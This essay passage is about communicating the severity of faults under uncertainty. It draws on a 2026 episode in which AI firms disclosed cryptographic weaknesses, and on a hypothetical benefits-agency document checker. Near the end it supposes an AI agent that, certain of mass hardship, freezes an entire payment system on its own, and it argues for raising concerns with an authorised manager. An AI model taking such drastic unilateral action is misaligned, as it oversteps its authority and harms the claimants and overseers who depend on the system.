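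The two American statements of December 2 cover different questions, though they seem to conflict. In its notice, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks whether they needed to replace their cryptography, and it counted the danger from quantum computers as part of the "significant threat". In the joint statement, the three agencies assessed whether the new discoveries already endangered cryptography on a large scale.

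A threat can matter to someone with long-lived secrets years before anyone can carry it out. According to a test by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data are at risk if the years they must stay secret plus the years needed to switch to new encryption exceed the years until someone can break the current encryption.

Suppose a practical attack is eight years away and the switch takes three. A bank's one-time login code is safe because it needs to stay secret for only a few minutes. But a diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years is at risk, because 25 + 3 is far more than 8. An adversary could record the message today and read it in 2034, 17 years too early. The diplomats can prevent this only by acting now.

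The agencies also left open a threat that was immediate but narrow, widespread but distant, or neither, because they ruled out only one that was "immediate and widespread". Whitehouse ruled out more by saying there was no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which doesn't exclude one to governments. All four statements would be true if a few well-funded states might eventually exploit the weakness and the systems that had it would take years to replace, but this is an inference that none of the four confirmed.

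The statements differed more in the action they seemed to call for. In R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton noticed that the NSA called for immediate action but recommended steps that would take months or years. For example, an operator has to set up new certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites and software, before issuing new certificates. Dalton thought "immediately" should mean starting now, since trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

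The UK's advice was easier to apply because it distinguished between audiences. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended "a measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### How the claims grew

Anthropic had published separate research on November 30 about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found that it didn't threaten systems in use, but many people confused it with the secret discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" and online fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

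Some claims became broader as people repeated them. The three agencies wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported a government warning that AI was getting closer to cracking "the encryption that underpins all of modern life", but also stressed that experts had no evidence that AI had cracked it.

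Readers also treated a precaution as evidence. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that the agency didn't claim anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. He may have been right, but the list alone wasn't enough to establish that.

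Axios published both alarming and reassuring accounts. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) called earlier viral rumours overblown but the NSA's warning serious. Four days later, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that AI companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that officials and companies were struggling to warn the public without causing panic, and that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

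How the condition "enough computing power" affects the forecast depends on the amount needed. Several governments could soon obtain the computing power for an attack that needs a leading AI company's computers for a month, but nobody could obtain enough for one that needs all the world's computers for a century.

### A form of report

People can avoid much of this confusion by answering five questions separately whenever they report a fault:

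1. What is the fault, and how sure is the person reporting it?
2. What would have to happen for the effects to spread?
3. What is still unknown?
4. What evidence would change the assessment?
5. What should each group of people do now?

A fault report should distinguish what nobody knows from what someone is withholding. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the difficulty of an attack was unknown or secret. An organisation can have good reasons for secrecy, since naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look. But it can still say that it is withholding something, explain why, and say when it expects to publish more.

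Numbers also help, because people read phrases like "significant threat" very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The next table shows what the benefits agency could write about its document checker. S is still the claim that more than 10,000 valid claimants will lose payments for over a month within a year.

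| Part of the report | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| Fault and confidence | In tests, the model wrongly rejected 30 of 1,000 valid phone photographs of payslips. The true rate for similar photographs is probably between 2% and 4%. The offices may run a slightly different version, so testers are 95% sure that the deployed model has the fault. |
| Conditions for spread | At 80,000 photographs a year, the model would wrongly reject about 2,400. Claimants lose money if staff let the rejections stand, and they lose it for longer if appeals are slow. S would require delays that reach other claimants, or causes outside the model. |
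| Unknown | Nobody has measured appeal times in most offices, or how many people would stop applying after bad publicity. If the fault is present, the probability of S is between 1% and 30%. The agency is withholding no test results. |
| What would change the assessment | More than 4,000 month-long losses in the first four months would make S likely. Fewer than 500 would make it unlikely. |
| What to do now | From today, caseworkers check every rejected photograph. Claimants can keep sending photographs and should appeal if the agency rejects one. The supplier tests a repaired model by March 15, and the agency updates this report the same day. |

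The fault in the second row occurs in forty offices, but its 2,400 wrong rejections a year would affect at most 2,400 people, less than a quarter of the 10,000 some readers might expect. Caseworkers would catch some of these errors. They missed 10% of planted errors in a quiet week and 60% in a busy one, so between 240 and 1,440 wrong rejections a year would get past them.

Most people will see only the headline. "AI error could cut off thousands" omits the conditions under which that would happen, and "Checker is 97% accurate" leaves out the people affected by the other 3%. The agency could write "Benefits software wrongly rejects about 3% of payslip photos; staff now checking every rejection", which gives the fault and the response without predicting the total harm.

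The agency should also keep old versions of the report. If its estimate of S rises from 10% to 40%, readers can then see whether the appeal records changed or the agency just became more worried.

### What an AI system should say

An AI system may find a fault itself, or a user may ask it what effects a reported fault will have. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published documents on how their models should handle uncertainty.

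In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, and generally to avoid being deliberately vague.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does.

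This guidance is harder to follow when an answer contains both a local claim and a systemic one. The user may doubt a fault that testers have confirmed if the model hedges everything, or mistake a guess about society for a finding if it sounds confident throughout. The model should give each claim its own level of confidence.

Suppose someone asked a chatbot on December 5, 2026, whether the encryption news meant their bank account was in danger. An alarmist answer would be: "AI has broken the encryption that protects your bank. Move your savings while you still can." A complacent one would be: "Don't worry. Experts have confirmed that today's encryption is secure." Officials had confirmed a weakness in some cryptography, which the first answer treats as a disaster and the second denies.

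A better answer would be:

> "Researchers have found a weakness in some encryption in use today. They haven't said publicly which kind, or how hard it would be to exploit. The UK's cyber agency doesn't expect criminals to be able to use it and says people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. You don't need to move your money, but it's a good idea to keep automatic updates on. If you run a system that holds long-term secrets, it's a good idea to start planning the switch to post-quantum encryption now."

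This answer describes the weakness with confidence, attributes the reassurance to people who know more, and gives advice that makes sense despite the unknowns. It would need to change if officials published more information.

A user might insist on a number. In the benefits office case, a model that hasn't seen the appeal records could still estimate that S is perhaps 3% likely if caseworkers check every rejection and 25% likely if nobody does. It should explain that these are rough judgements. The agency would learn more from these two estimates than from "it's impossible to say", and it would know to find out first whether caseworkers check the rejections.

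When an AI agent finds a fault itself, it should report what it observed before what it infers. If it tried 200 document formats and only one failed badly, it should say that it tried 200. It should also name the version it tested and say whether it saw any claimant lose money.

Overstating the harm is especially risky if the agent can act on its own conclusions. An agent that became certain of mass hardship might freeze the whole payment system to prevent it, and so cause that hardship. In the constitution, Anthropic generally prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action alone. The agent could tell the manager who has the authority to switch the model off, and let her weigh the delay a shutdown would cause.

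One model may also give similar answers to a very large number of people, so the same mistake can lead many of them to act in the same way. If a million people asked about the encryption news and 2% followed bad advice to withdraw their savings, 20,000 people would be withdrawing money because of a weakness that nobody had exploited.

### Could careful wording delay action?

A manager who reads that the probability of S is "between 1% and 30%" may put the report aside, whereas "thousands face hardship" would get her attention. The encryption case gives this objection some support. Whitehouse complained that some organisations treated the deadlines for switching as optional. Dalton found the NSA's urgency "slightly alarmist" but welcomed it because it might persuade people to stop delaying.

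But advice can be urgent without exaggerating the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI said there was no immediate threat to the public, and in the same statement they brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations may not respond as quickly, because they know less about the weakness. Still, the agency can tell its caseworkers to start checking rejections today without having a view on S, since a precaution that takes little effort can be worth taking whatever the probability of S.

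Exaggeration can also do harm. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without years of planning and testing, that could take down important systems. Dalton reports that only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant US government certification as of September, so frightened buyers might have few good options.

Repeated false alarms would also make later warnings less effective. Suppose an agency warns about 20 faults, each with a 5% chance of causing widespread harm. On average, one will. If the agency says every time that widespread harm is coming, it will be wrong about 19 times, and people may ignore its warning about the fault that does cause it. If it gives the chance as 5% each time, the outcomes will roughly match its estimate.

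The objection is strongest in emergencies. When CrowdStrike's update was crashing computers around the world, every minute spent on a careful report would have let more machines fail. Someone in that position should stop the release first and answer the five questions afterwards. A short message stating the fault and the action is enough at first.

### Could developers disown later harm?

Separating the two claims might also give companies an excuse. The supplier of the document checker could admit to the 3% error rate and blame everything else on the offices, which chose to let rejections stand. The offices could blame the supplier for the errors and the legislature for the appeal budget. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a bad result, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible.

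But people can be responsible for harm even if they weren't sure it would happen. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't predict whether a child will fire it, but is still to blame if one does. Responsibility depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the person contributed to it and what they could reasonably have done to prevent it. A supplier that knew S had a 1% to 30% chance of happening and did nothing knowingly put other people's money at risk.

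A written report can make responsibility harder to escape. If the supplier writes that wrong rejections will stop payments unless caseworkers check them, it can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem, and the offices that received the warning can't claim ignorance. In the Horizon case, by contrast, some Fujitsu employees knew that the software could show false losses, but postmasters had no way to prove it.

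The encryption case shows how an accurate local claim can serve as an excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", so the companies didn't create them. But a weakness is more dangerous once somebody knows how to use it. The companies are responsible for protecting their methods and models, and they say they have restricted access and tightened security. Governments have similar duties. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it had, it would share responsibility for the time everyone else lost.

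Some developers may avoid investigating downstream harm so that they can truthfully call it unknown. The agency can make this harder with a contract that requires the supplier to retest the model every quarter and examine a sample of successful appeals. For every important unknown, the report should name the person who will investigate it and the date she will publish her findings.

A supplier can also use conditions as an excuse. It might say that its model is safe as long as caseworkers check every rejection, while advertising the same model as a way to employ fewer caseworkers. It would then share the blame for the missing checks, because it had encouraged the offices to cut the staff its safety claim depended on.
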